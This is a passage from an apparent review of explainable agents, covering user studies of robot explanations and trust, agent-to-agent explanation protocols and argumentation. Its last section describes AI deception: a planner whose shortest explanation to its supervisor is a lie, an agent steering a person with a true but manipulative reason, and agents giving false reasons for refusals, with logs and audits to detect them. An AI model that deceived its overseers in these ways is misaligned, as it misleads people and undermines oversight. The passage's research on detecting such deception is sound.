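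The study can't show that explanations raised trust, because every participant saw them. Participants said how much they trusted SAM because it could explain its actions, and their answers correlated moderately (0.46) with their general trust in technology. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because a moderate correlation means explanations could also affect trust, though so could other things. They also argue that trust in SAM can't have affected answers to the general questions, since participants answered them before reading about SAM, but elsewhere they describe the survey as asking those questions afterwards.

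### When a robot should explain itself

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied when people want an explanation and what it should contain. Their 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and academic staff. Each participant saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and normally read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected. In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is near the table with the cups, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

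The more surprised participants were, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3. Wang and colleagues say this made people more than three times as likely to want one, but tripling the odds doesn't triple the probability. If the ratings entered their model as 1 to 5, the published figures imply that the probability rises from 42% for people who weren't surprised at all to 71% at the next point and 89% at the one after. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, and the model doesn't seem to account for repeated answers from the same person, so the estimates are probably less certain than they look.

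Participants also rated six types of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

| Contents of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action itself | 1.53 |

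The two lowest scores make sense because repeating the action doesn't explain it, and a user who has just given the robot an order already knows the goal. Among the other four, extra material seems to have made explanations less useful, although Wang and colleagues don't report whether the differences are statistically significant.

These results are consistent with the SAM study. Participants liked a valuing best in one study and the robot's circumstances best in the other, but in both they preferred the information that explained what was surprising. The best content may also depend on the listener. Kopecka, Such and Luck examined how people's views of a household robot, such as how rational and autonomous they think it is, affect how useful they find explanations based on beliefs, goals or both.

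Wang and colleagues used their findings to design two algorithms. One decides which actions to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it checks the steps against these lists:

```
for each pair of consecutive actions (a, b) in the plan:
    if b is not in expected[a]:
        mark b for explanation
        add b to expected[a]
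```

A developer can fill in common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep separate lists for different users. If the lists start empty, the robot explains each pair only the first time it comes up.

The other algorithm composes the explanation just before the robot does a marked action. It collects the context conditions of the current plan and the plans above it, then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to that point. For the dishwasher, the explanation would be something like "The dishwasher door is closed, so I'm going there to open it."

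The lists are a very simple model of what surprises people, because they record actions without the reasons for them. Suppose the robot goes from the table to the dishwasher on Monday to open the door, and explains the trip. If it makes the same trip on Tuesday because the dishwasher is leaking, it will say nothing, though the user may be just as puzzled.

The published loop also never checks the first action of a plan. Going to the dishwasher is probably the first step in the plan for opening it, so the robot might not explain that action, which Wang and colleagues use as their example. The algorithm that composes explanations doesn't pick out the key conditions, so for an action deep in a hierarchy of plans, it could produce the kind of long list that participants found less useful. Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in Jason but haven't yet tested them with users.

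### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff's 2026 experiment is more informative about trust because some participants received no explanation. He recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, then another 27 whose answers to different questions about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. The published averages imply that 35 of them received full explanations, 34 contrastive explanations and 35 none.

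Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one pancake scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

After each scenario, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether they believed it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. After the third scenario for each system, everyone answered a longer set of questions about trust. Finally, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

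The median trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither type produced a significantly different level of trust from no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining an action raises trust. The difference between the two types may be due as much to full explanations lowering trust as to contrastive ones raising it.

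The medians for full explanations are slightly uncertain because Winikoff reports them differently in two passages. The table uses the figures from his comparison with contrastive explanations. His comparison with no explanation gives 3.17 for the robot and 3 for the drone, so the numbers are probably swapped in one of the passages. The mismatch appears in both the proceedings version and the longer version with supplementary material. Either way, full explanations have the lowest median for both systems.

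The results for individual scenarios are more surprising:

| Action | Preferred explanation | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| The robot mixes the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| The robot flips a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
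| The drone flies to a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| The drone hands over supplies | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| The drone flies to the depot | No significant preference | No significant difference |

For the spatula and the charging station, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both. Yet participants who had received that explanation earlier were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. A developer who asked users only which explanation they liked would have chosen the one that made them doubt a correct action. Winikoff notes that Amitai and colleagues, in another setting, also found that the explanations people preferred differed from the ones that worked best.

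Some of the effects may have been large. In the cupboard scenario, people judged the action of taking pancake ingredients out of a cupboard. If Winikoff scored "no", "unsure" and "yes" as 1, 2 and 3, the averages imply that at least 12 of the 35 people given the full explanation did not answer "yes", compared with at most five of the 34 given the contrastive explanation.

The evidence that full explanations are worse than none is weaker. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, were 0.010 for the spatula and 0.012 for the charging station. Winikoff corrected for comparing several groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six gives 0.008, and both p-values are slightly above that. Compared with no explanation, full explanations significantly reduced only the belief that the system acted correctly,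 although Winikoff writes that they reduced trust.

Contrastive explanations improved participants' reported understanding in only one of the six scenarios, the one where the robot mixed by hand. They made no significant difference to ratings of quality or level of detail in any scenario.

### Why a full explanation might do harm

Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence, but the lengths of the explanations in the experiment don't fit this very well. The full explanations for the spatula and the charging station had four factors each. Those for delivering supplies and flying to the depot had seven, but they didn't significantly reduce belief that the drone had acted correctly. Participants also didn't find the full explanations significantly more over-detailed than the contrastive ones. With about 35 people in each group, though, the experiment could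 easily have missed a moderate effect.

Another possibility is that people are put off by explanations that tell them what they already know. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations from a health app for children with type 1 diabetes made participants less likely to follow its recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that this redundancy was the reason. A pancake robot that gives "I want to make pancakes" as a reason might have the same effect.

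The mismatched foils described earlier may be why people preferred the full explanations for the spatula and the charging station. Those mismatches can't be why full explanations did worse than no explanation, because a full explanation doesn't assume a foil.

An explanation might also give people a reason for doubt. Before flying to charge, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescue worker. Its full explanation included its goal of supporting search and rescue and the fact that it had received no new requests. This may have reminded readers that someone was already waiting for help.

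The way Winikoff presented the scenarios also made it hard for any explanation to do better than none. All participants read that the drone's battery was low before they learned what it did, and that the robot had no mixer before they learned that it mixed by hand. The group without explanations therefore already knew the main reasons, which the explanations mostly repeated. Someone who sees a real drone leave probably doesn't know how much charge it has, so an explanation could help them more.

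The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of brevity. Four of the six contrastive explanations didn't mention the foil, so participants just saw a shorter list of reasons. To test whether choosing reasons to fit a foil matters, a researcher could add a group that receives equally short explanations with different reasons.

### Testing people on systems that make mistakes

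The system acted correctly in all six scenarios, so trusting it was always appropriate. The experiment therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations would also make people trust a system that was doing the wrong thing.

The scenarios did contain one kind of mistake. In the full explanations for both delivery scenarios, the drone falsely claimed that it had a task to guide the rescue worker. Participants who read this claim didn't rate the explanation's quality significantly lower, and weren't significantly less confident in the drone, than those who read the contrastive version, which left the claim out. The drone's actions were still correct, so this is only a hint that people may overlook a false reason.

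The survey format also limits the findings. Participants didn't have to depend on the robot or the drone, and they judged their own understanding. People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. Winikoff based his question about understanding on a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. He also excluded people with inconsistent trust scores, who made up about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks. If one type of explanation made people's trust more changeable, the group that saw it would have lost more of the people it affected.

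A test of appropriate trust would include wrong actions as well as right ones, and participants would approve or stop each action before learning its outcome. The researcher could then compare how often each group approved right and wrong actions, as in the invented example of the drone operator. The test could include the delivery robot that mistook a coat stand for a person. The explanation "there was a person ahead" would help if it led participants to look at the camera image and notice the coat stand, but it would do harm if they accepted it and left the robot waiting in the corridor.

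Some experiments have tested people's performance as well as their opinions. Winikoff describes one by Omeiza and colleagues on autonomous vehicles. Participants who received contrastive explanations didn't understand the vehicles significantly better than those who received ordinary answers to why-questions, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that used a virtual search-and-rescue task to compare always explaining, explaining on request and never explaining. Well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

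*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) discusses how explanations can help people and agents coordinate when their tasks depend on one another. Such teams are useful for experiments because a misunderstanding can waste time or spoil the result, and a researcher can measure both. People's behavior can still be hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent was right. When the children's health app explained its recommendations, participants followed fewer of them. The explanations did harm if the recommendations were good, but may have helped if they were bad.

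## Agents explaining themselves to other agents

An agent can also explain its actions to another program. If the coffee agent asks a second agent for a staff card and is refused, knowing the reason could help it decide whether to ask again or go to the shop. Researchers have rarely studied such exchanges. In *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020) note that in almost all the papers Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, agents explained their behaviour to people. Dennis and Oren's dialogue comes close to an exchange between agents, because a second copy of the program stood in for the human.

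Length matters much less in an explanation for an agent than in one for a person, because an agent can process 25 factors about as easily as two. But a person who hears "Ann was out" can guess that Ann was out of her office, whereas an agent can use the message only if it already has a symbol with that meaning.

### Omicini's case for explaining to agents

In *Not just for humans*, Omicini (2020) argues that agents should be able to explain themselves first of all to other agents. He focuses on open multi-agent systems, where agents with different designs have to work together. His example is a system that advises people on legal decisions. Some of its agents are neural networks trained on legal databases, and others apply logic to a symbolic version of the law. The agents have to agree on a well-reasoned proposal before showing it to the people who decide.

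His argument has three premises:

1. Agents are opaque. One agent can read another's messages but can't see the process that led to them.
2. Agents can't assume that messages are sincere. Some agent communication languages, which define what messages between agents mean, assume that agents say only what they believe. Omicini considers this impractical in a real open system.
3. Reputation can't fill the gap. He thinks trust and reputation hardly work when a system is open and keeps changing, and that they don't scale up easily.

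Omicini concludes that agents should share their reasoning as well as their knowledge, in a symbolic form that other agents can process. Every agent, including a neural network, would have a module that produces this symbolic account. He also draws an analogy with people, who build a shared culture by putting what they know, including their intuitions, into a form others can follow. He concedes that analogies can mislead, but thinks comparisons with people have often worked well for agents.

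Omicini defines explanation as a change of representation made by the explainer. The idea comes from the teaching of mathematics. A teacher can switch to another kind of representation, such as a drawing of the curve that an equation describes, or stay with equations and rewrite the curve in different coordinates. Both count as explaining, whether or not the student understands. This definition avoids the question of what it would mean for a program to understand something. But it is much broader than Miller's, because turning a table of temperatures into a graph counts as an explanation even though it doesn't answer a why-question.

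The premises support a weaker conclusion, that agents need to share more than bare claims, though not necessarily their reasoning. Suppose the delivery robot tells a second robot that there is a person in the corridor. If it also sends the camera image, the second robot could run its own classifier and perhaps recognise the coat stand, without knowing anything about how the first robot reasons.

Agents can also send each other proofs. If one robot claims that a route on a shared map avoids every closed door, a second robot can check each step of the proof without trusting the first. The proof doesn't have to describe how the first robot found the route, so it is a justification rather than an explanation.

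Agents can also make commitments. The first robot could promise to leave the corridor by noon and to accept a penalty if it doesn't. Other agents can check whether it keeps the promise without knowing what it believes. Munindar Singh, whose 1998 paper Omicini cites on the problem of sincerity, proposed giving messages a public meaning based on commitments like this one.

Each alternative to an explanation has limits. The second robot may have no classifier, and no proof can establish that a person is in the corridor. A commitment lets others predict what the robot will do, but not what would make it change its plan. An explanation identifies which beliefs mattered. If the coffee agent reports that it is going to the kitchen because a staff card is available, an agent that has just borrowed the card can correct it. A list of everything the coffee agent believes would contain the same mistake,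 but the other agent wouldn't know that it was worth correcting.

This benefit depends on cooperation. An agent that lies about its beliefs can also lie about its reasons, so the second premise counts against explanations as much as against any other message. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, in their formal model, that the explainer offers only explanations it can fully justify to itself. Omicini argues for building explanation into every agent, but he reports no experiment and gives no figures for how well reputation works in large systems.

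### Three arguments about a broken arm

To dispute each other's reasons, agents need a way to represent reasons against a conclusion as well as for it. Formal argumentation provides one. In the version Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, a framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A program then works out which arguments can be accepted together.

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues use the example of BOB, a rescue robot that takes severely injured people to hospital and everyone else to a shelter. BOB finds a man with a fractured arm and can construct three arguments about him:

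```
Bone:  he has a fractured bone, so he is severely injured
Arm:   the fracture is in his arm, so he is not severely injured
Open:  the fracture is open, so he is severely injured
```

Bone and Arm contradict each other and both rely on rules that allow exceptions, so each attacks the other. Open relies on a rule without exceptions. Suppose that it therefore attacks Arm, but Arm can't attack it back. The program proceeds like this:

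1. Nothing attacks Open, so the program accepts it.
2. Open attacks Arm, so the program rejects Arm.
3. Only Arm attacked Bone, so the program accepts Bone.

The accepted set is Bone and Open, and BOB concludes that the man is severely injured. The set is acceptable because no argument in it attacks another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back.

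Now suppose Arm can attack Open as well. Every argument then has an attacker, so the program can't get past step 1. The procedure above finds what Dung called the grounded extension, the most cautious choice, which is empty here. A less cautious program looks for preferred extensions, the largest sets that meet both conditions. There are two: Bone and Open together, and Arm alone. The first supports taking the man to hospital and the second supports taking him to the shelter, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

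The paper on BOB gives two versions of the attacks between arguments. It defines contradictory arguments as attacking each other whatever rules they rely on, and its first list of attacks includes one from Arm to Open. That list produces two preferred extensions, but the paper reports only the one that leads to the hospital. The record BOB later uses to explain itself omits the attack, so the hospital is the only possible outcome. The researchers probably intended this second version, since BOB explains that an open fracture means a severe injury "without exception".

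It would be useful for another agent to know whether the arguments conclusively support an action. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) includes this in the explanation. An agent reports whether the argument for its action is in every extension or only in one, and why the argument is acceptable: either nothing attacks it, or accepted arguments attack all its attackers.

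Such a report isn't enough if the framework records only the arguments' names and attacks. Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla point out that arguments in an abstract framework have no internal structure to generate an explanation from. An agent that knew only that Open attacks Arm couldn't explain how the man's fracture was relevant. BOB can, because it builds each argument from facts and rules and keeps those facts and rules.

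### How BOB chooses a goal

A BDI agent turns a desire into an intention in one step, which Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues consider too coarse for a good explanation. They use a model by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri in which a goal must pass through four stages, and BOB builds a separate framework of arguments for each stage.

| Stage | The goal passes if | Why BOB's hospital goal passes |
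|---|---|---|
| Activation | BOB accepts an argument for adopting it | The man is severely injured |
| Evaluation | BOB accepts no argument against pursuing it | A new supply of beds has arrived |
| Deliberation | It conflicts with no other goal, or it is the most valuable | It is the most valuable |
| Checking | BOB has a plan for it and the plan's context condition holds | Both are true |

BOB stores the arguments and attacks that affected each goal. When someone asks about a goal, it can give a partial explanation, containing only the arguments it accepted, or a complete one that adds the rejected arguments and the attacks. If another robot asks why BOB took the man to hospital instead of the shelter, the partial explanation is that the man had an open fracture of the arm and was therefore severely injured. The complete one adds that a fractured arm might not have counted as severe, in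 which case the man could have gone to the shelter, but the open fracture ruled this out.

The complete explanation is more useful to a robot that knows something BOB doesn't. If the other robot has seen that the fracture isn't open, it can remove the open-fracture argument and find that Bone and Arm cancel out, so the case for the hospital is no longer settled. From the partial explanation, it would probably conclude that any fractured bone is reason enough for the hospital.

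BOB's reasoning about the hospital bed is less reassuring because it relies on a tie-breaking rule that no explanation built from arguments will contain. BOB believes that no bed is available, but it also believes that new beds have arrived, which suggests that one is. These arguments attack each other and produce two preferred extensions, one that allows the goal and one that blocks it. BOB chooses the first because it allows the goal, but the arguments themselves don't support this choice.

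Neither of BOB's published answers mentions the bed, which would presumably matter more than the bone to an agent managing the hospital's admissions. By definition, both kinds of explanation should collect reasons from all four stages, but these answers use only the first.

The deliberation stage explains little. BOB starts with the belief that taking the man to hospital is its most valuable goal, with no argument for that belief. Somebody in another zone has also asked for help. BOB adopts the goal of going there but doesn't choose it, and its record of why is empty. If that person's own robot asked why nobody came, BOB could report only that it had found no argument for going.

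In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues later added rules for cancelling goals and used a simulator that answers questions in English about why a goal changed status. They proved that an argument supports every such change and that the agent keeps a record of the path. They didn't test whether the explanations help people or software.

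BOB works out its arguments alone, but two agents in a dispute may each have arguments the other lacks. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), each agent has a private set of arguments, each scored for strength. The agents take turns adding supporting or attacking arguments to a shared exchange. An agent with the "shallow" strategy presents the strongest arguments for its side all at once, up to a fixed number, much as most explanation methods deliver everything in a single message. If the other agent never replies, the exchange contains only one side, so it can't represent the disagreement.

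### Thirteen messages for asking why

Agents that exchange explanations also have to agree on who may send what, and when. *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) specifies these rules for an agent that makes recommendations. The agent explains a recommendation only when asked, because unrequested explanations can burden the recipient. In an earlier protocol for nutrition advice, the agent attached an explanation to every recommendation.

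| Message | Sender | Purpose | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Recipient | Ask for a recommendation | Recommendation |
| Recommendation | Explainer | Recommend something | Accept, Disapprove, Collision, Why, WhyNot |
| Accept | Recipient | Take the recommendation | None |
| Disapprove | Recipient | Reject it for a stated reason, such as "not today" | Recommendation |
| Collision | Recipient | Reject it because of a lasting preference | Recommendation |
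| Why | Recipient | Ask for an explanation | Details |
| Details | Explainer | Explain the recommendation | Accept, Disapprove, Collision, Unclear |
| Unclear | Recipient | Ask for a better explanation | Details |
| WhyNot | Recipient | Ask why the explainer didn't recommend a named alternative | Comparison, Invalid |
| Comparison | Explainer | Compare the two, if the alternative is acceptable | Accept, Prefer |
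| Invalid | Explainer | Explain why the alternative is unacceptable | Accept, Override |
| Prefer | Recipient | Choose the acceptable alternative | None |
| Override | Recipient | Insist on the unacceptable alternative | None |

In Ciatto and colleagues' example, the recipient sends a Query about where to eat, and the explainer recommends an Asian restaurant. The recipient sends Why. The explainer replies that the restaurant is close and well rated, and that the recipient likes sushi. The recipient sends Unclear, and the explainer gives its general rule, which is to recommend the highest-rated restaurant within a kilometre that suits the recipient's tastes.

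Alternatively, the recipient could respond to the recommendation with WhyNot and name a steakhouse. If the steakhouse is acceptable, the explainer might reply that the Asian restaurant is closer. If steak conflicts with the recipient's diet, the explainer sends Invalid and gives that as the reason. The recipient can still override the explainer, which should then update what it knows about the recipient.

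Nearly every message repeats the original query and the recommendation it refers to, so the recipient doesn't have to remember the conversation so far. This would help an agent dealing with many others at once.

The protocol fixes the order of the messages but leaves their contents to developers, so an explainer could answer every Why with "because it is the best" and still follow the rules. Ciatto and colleagues suggest using logic for the contents. The query would be a goal with a blank, the recommendation would fill the blank, and the explanation would be the chain of rules that led to the recommendation. Another agent could then check the chain.

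Some of the rules suit people better than programs. The protocol as described sets no limit on how often a recipient may send Unclear. A person will give up after a few attempts, but two badly written programs could continue indefinitely. After a Comparison, the recipient has to choose one of the two options and can't ask about the comparison. These gaps matter less for the users Ciatto and colleagues mostly have in mind, people communicating through a proxy agent. Their Python library, PyXMas, implements the protocol for agents of either kind, but they haven't yet tested whether its explanations benefit the recipient.

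### Ratify, revise, refute or reject

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, ask how to tell from the messages alone whether agents can use each other's explanations. Each agent has a hypothesis, which it uses to make a prediction about a case and explain that prediction. It can also learn from the messages it receives. It has one test for whether two predictions match and another for whether two explanations agree.

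A session is about one case. One agent opens it with INIT, normally giving its prediction and explanation, and either agent can close it with TERM. In between, an agent compares each message with its own view and chooses a reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

In the two mixed cases, the agent first tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both fit the sender's, it replies REVISE. Otherwise it replies REFUTE. Either reply includes the agent's current prediction and explanation.

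Suppose two agents want to know whether Ann is in her office:

1. The first agent sends INIT. It predicts that Ann is out, because it is Tuesday and she teaches on Tuesdays.
2. The second agent also predicts that she is out, but because her light is off. The predictions match and the explanations don't. It learns the rule about Tuesdays, finds that it can now give the same explanation, and sends REVISE.
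3. The first agent compares the new message with its own view, finds that everything fits, and sends RATIFY.
4. The second agent sends TERM.

Baskar and colleagues call a session one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. The session is two-way intelligible if this is true of both agents, as it is here.

To prevent sessions from looping, the agents must be compatible, meaning they always make the same judgment about whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Baskar and colleagues prove that every session ends if compatible agents also limit how often they repeat the same reply. This rules out the endless exchange that Ciatto and colleagues' rules seem to allow.

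Compatibility may be hard to achieve. An agent can check whether two explanations are equivalent when they are logical rules, but Baskar and colleagues expect that judging explanations in ordinary language may take a model learned from data. Equivalence is also a demanding test. If one agent explains a trip to the kitchen by the staff card and another by the lack of money, both may be right, but their explanations aren't equivalent.

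More strangely, an agent that disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation replies REJECT without trying to learn, though it may have the most to gain from the message. It can still learn when it receives the closing TERM, but it can't find out during the session where the disagreement lies, which is the purpose of Dennis and Oren's dialogue.

The definition of intelligibility also misses cases where an agent understands an explanation but disagrees with it. Baskar and colleagues apply it to a radiologist's comments on a program that looked for Covid-19 in 30 X-rays and explained its conclusions. They translate the comments into 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, so only 17 of the 30 sessions count as intelligible for the radiologist. In one of the other 13, the radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the right upper lung that was consistent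 with Covid, which would be hard to do without understanding the explanation.

Baskar and colleagues start from informal principles that treat refuting an explanation as a sign of understanding it. By those principles, 28 of the 30 explanations were intelligible. Their definition is stricter because an observer who sees only the word REFUTE can't tell whether the agent understood the explanation and found a mistake or didn't understand it at all. The protocol therefore detects agreement or learning, and agents can agree on a false conclusion.

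### Measuring the benefit to the recipient

All four of Baskar and colleagues' case studies involve a person and a machine, and the researchers assigned the message types to existing records. But in three of the studies the machine received the explanations, and these studies contain some of the clearest figures on what software gains from an explanation.

One study concerned neural networks that predict how molecules behave, such as how toxic they are. Dash and colleagues gave the networks logical statements about each molecule, built from chemists' knowledge of features such as ring structures. They compared performance with and without the statements on 73 sets of data:

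| Type of network | Better with the statements | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 | 9 | 1 |

The gain was very consistent, but the statements may not count as explanations. They described each molecule in terms chemists find relevant, which is close to sharing better data.

PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results, received feedback that was more like reasons. It showed a pathologist its conclusion and the rules that had led to it. If the pathologist disagreed, they supplied a correction, and PEIRS added or changed a rule to fit. Over about 120 working days, it grew from roughly 200 rules to 950. Its conclusion and explanation were both right about 92% of the time, and it was interpreting around 500 reports a day. A later commercial system that learned in the same way was still in use in 2022.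 These results show that a program can learn a great deal from corrections, but they don't show how much worse PEIRS would have done if the pathologist had only marked its conclusions right or wrong.

Agents have also taught other agents. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Guo and colleagues have a trained agent advise a student that is still learning. Ordinarily the teacher would only name the action to take. Here it gives its reasons as well, in four steps:

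1. The researchers record the teacher's behaviour and fit a decision tree to it. Each path through the tree is a series of tests on the situation and ends in an action.
2. When the teacher gives advice, it sends the action and the path that leads to it.
3. The student puts the paths together and gradually rebuilds the teacher's tree.
4. The student uses the rebuilt tree to guide its own exploration, whatever learning algorithm it has.

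Guo and colleagues report that students learned faster and earned higher rewards than with existing advice methods. This makes sense because a path through the tree applies to every situation that passes the same tests, while an action alone applies only to the current one. The path faithfully explains the advice because the tree produced both, but it may not faithfully explain the teacher's original policy, which the tree only imitates.

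Agents with different interests may also benefit from giving each other reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Interest-Based Negotiation* (2011), Pasquier and colleagues simulated pairs of agents, some of which exchanged only offers and concessions, while others could also tell each other what they wanted the goods for and what else would serve the same purpose. Agents did better when they exchanged this information than when they bargained with offers alone.

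Suppose the coffee agent asks a second agent for a staff card, and the second agent refuses because it needs the card itself. If they can exchange only offers, the negotiation probably ends there. If the coffee agent explains that it wants the card to get coffee, the second agent can instead offer a pod for Ann's machine, a solution that the original request ruled out. But the second agent also learns how few alternatives the coffee agent has, and a less friendly agent could use that to demand more for the pod.

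None of these experiments separates the effect of an explanation from that of extra information. The student given a decision path received more information than the student given only an action, and the negotiators who gave reasons also revealed alternatives. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a control group the same amount of other useful information, such as more examples of the teacher's actions or a list of everything the other negotiator owns. If those agents did just as well, Omicini's agents could share data and leave out their reasoning.

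## Trust, accountability and oversight among many agents

The coffee agent told another agent why it wanted a staff card, and both could gain from the truth. But agents that want incompatible things each have a motive to give whatever reason gets the best result, so the recipient has to decide how much to trust the reason it is given.

### When a reason counts as evidence

Suppose the university requires any agent with a spare staff card to lend it, unless the agent's owner needs the card that day. The coffee agent asks for a card. The card agent refuses, explaining that its owner needs the card for a visitor. The card agent would rather keep the card whether or not there is a visitor, and it doesn't want the coffee agent to complain. *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* (Lorini, 2024) calls communication strategic when the participants' goals differ, as they do here, and cooperative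 when they coincide.

Suppose also that 60% of such refusals are justified. The card agent would mention a visitor whether or not its refusal was justified, so the coffee agent should still put the chance that it is justified at 60% after hearing the explanation. A reason is evidence only if the explainer is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false.

Now suppose the university's calendar system puts a digital signature on each entry, which the card agent can't forge. In 90% of justified refusals, the agent can attach a signed entry for the visit. It can also do so in 5% of unjustified ones, perhaps because the visitor has cancelled. The coffee agent's estimate then depends on what it receives:

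| What the card agent sends | Chance that its owner needs the card |
|---|---|
| The explanation, when no calendar exists | 60% |
| The explanation with a signed entry | 96% |
| The explanation without an entry, when it could have attached one | 14% |

A signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. If the card agent kept and signed its own log, it could sign a false belief about a visitor. The log would be more useful if the agent had to deposit each entry with a third party immediately. An entry deposited at nine is fairly good evidence if the request came at ten, because the agent had no particular reason to invent a visitor at nine.

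The card agent could also hand over its program and beliefs. The coffee agent could then test the stated reason as Debrief would, by repeating the decision without the belief about the visitor. But the card agent might have handed over a program it doesn't run, or added the belief about the visitor afterwards. The rerun only tests whether the belief affects the program's decision, so the coffee agent also needs a log to confirm which program and beliefs the card agent used.

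Deterring false reasons doesn't require checking every refusal. If a false reason gains the card agent 2 points and getting caught brings a 20-point penalty, checking more than one refusal in ten makes lying lose points on average. This works only if somebody can impose the penalty.

### The shortest explanation may be a lie

When a planner explains its plan by model reconciliation, every correction it gives must bring the recipient's model closer to the planner's own. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* noted that dropping this requirement would let the planner deceive people. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati later worked out what would happen without it.

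In one example, a supervisor called Dave asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a detour through the pump and fan room. Dave's map shows direct paths, so he asks why the robot chose the detour.

| Explanation | Changes to Dave's model | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
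| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |

After any of these answers, Dave can't find a better plan than the robot's, so all three pass the test for a complete explanation, and a program that prefers the shortest one will choose a lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also drop the requirement that the plan be optimal in the robot's own model, so the same procedure can then produce explanations that justify a bad plan.

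Lies are harder to search for than true explanations, because a true explanation can use only real differences between the two models. If there are ten differences, there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections. If the program may assert or deny any fact in either model, and each model contains 20 facts, there can be about a trillion sets. This gives only limited protection against lying, since a program that tries single changes first could find a short lie quickly.

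Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that somebody has to program such deception deliberately, except for the omissions in minimal explanations, which leave the recipient's other mistakes uncorrected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* raises the possibility that these omissions are also lies, and that explanations are too if the agent composes them after deciding, from a model it didn't use to decide. It then adopts a narrower definition, under which an agent lies when it communicates something it knows to be false.

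An overseer could test for lies in that sense if the robot's beliefs were recorded in a log it couldn't alter. For example, if the robot claimed that rubble blocked the door, the overseer could compare that claim with its recorded belief that the door was clear. Lorini proposes stating the ban on deception as a formal norm that an agent must not make someone believe something the agent believes is false.

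An agent can say something true and still hide its reason for saying it. In one of Lorini's examples, a conversational agent called Rob wants Ann to stop driving to work for the sake of the environment. Rob thinks Ann cares mostly about money, so it tells her that cycling is cheaper. Rob complies with the norm, but Ann doesn't learn what Rob is trying to achieve.

People may object less to lying to machines than to people. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue team in which one member could explain a winding route with a single false statement instead of several true ones. About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of telling it the lie. Support fell when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot. If developers agree, they may see little wrong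 with agents that lie to one another, even though those agents may pass the false information on to people.

False explanations can also do more harm than false answers alone. AEI, an American think tank, cites a study in which deceptive AI-generated explanations strengthened people's belief in false headlines more than wrong verdicts given without an explanation.

### Answering for a broken rule

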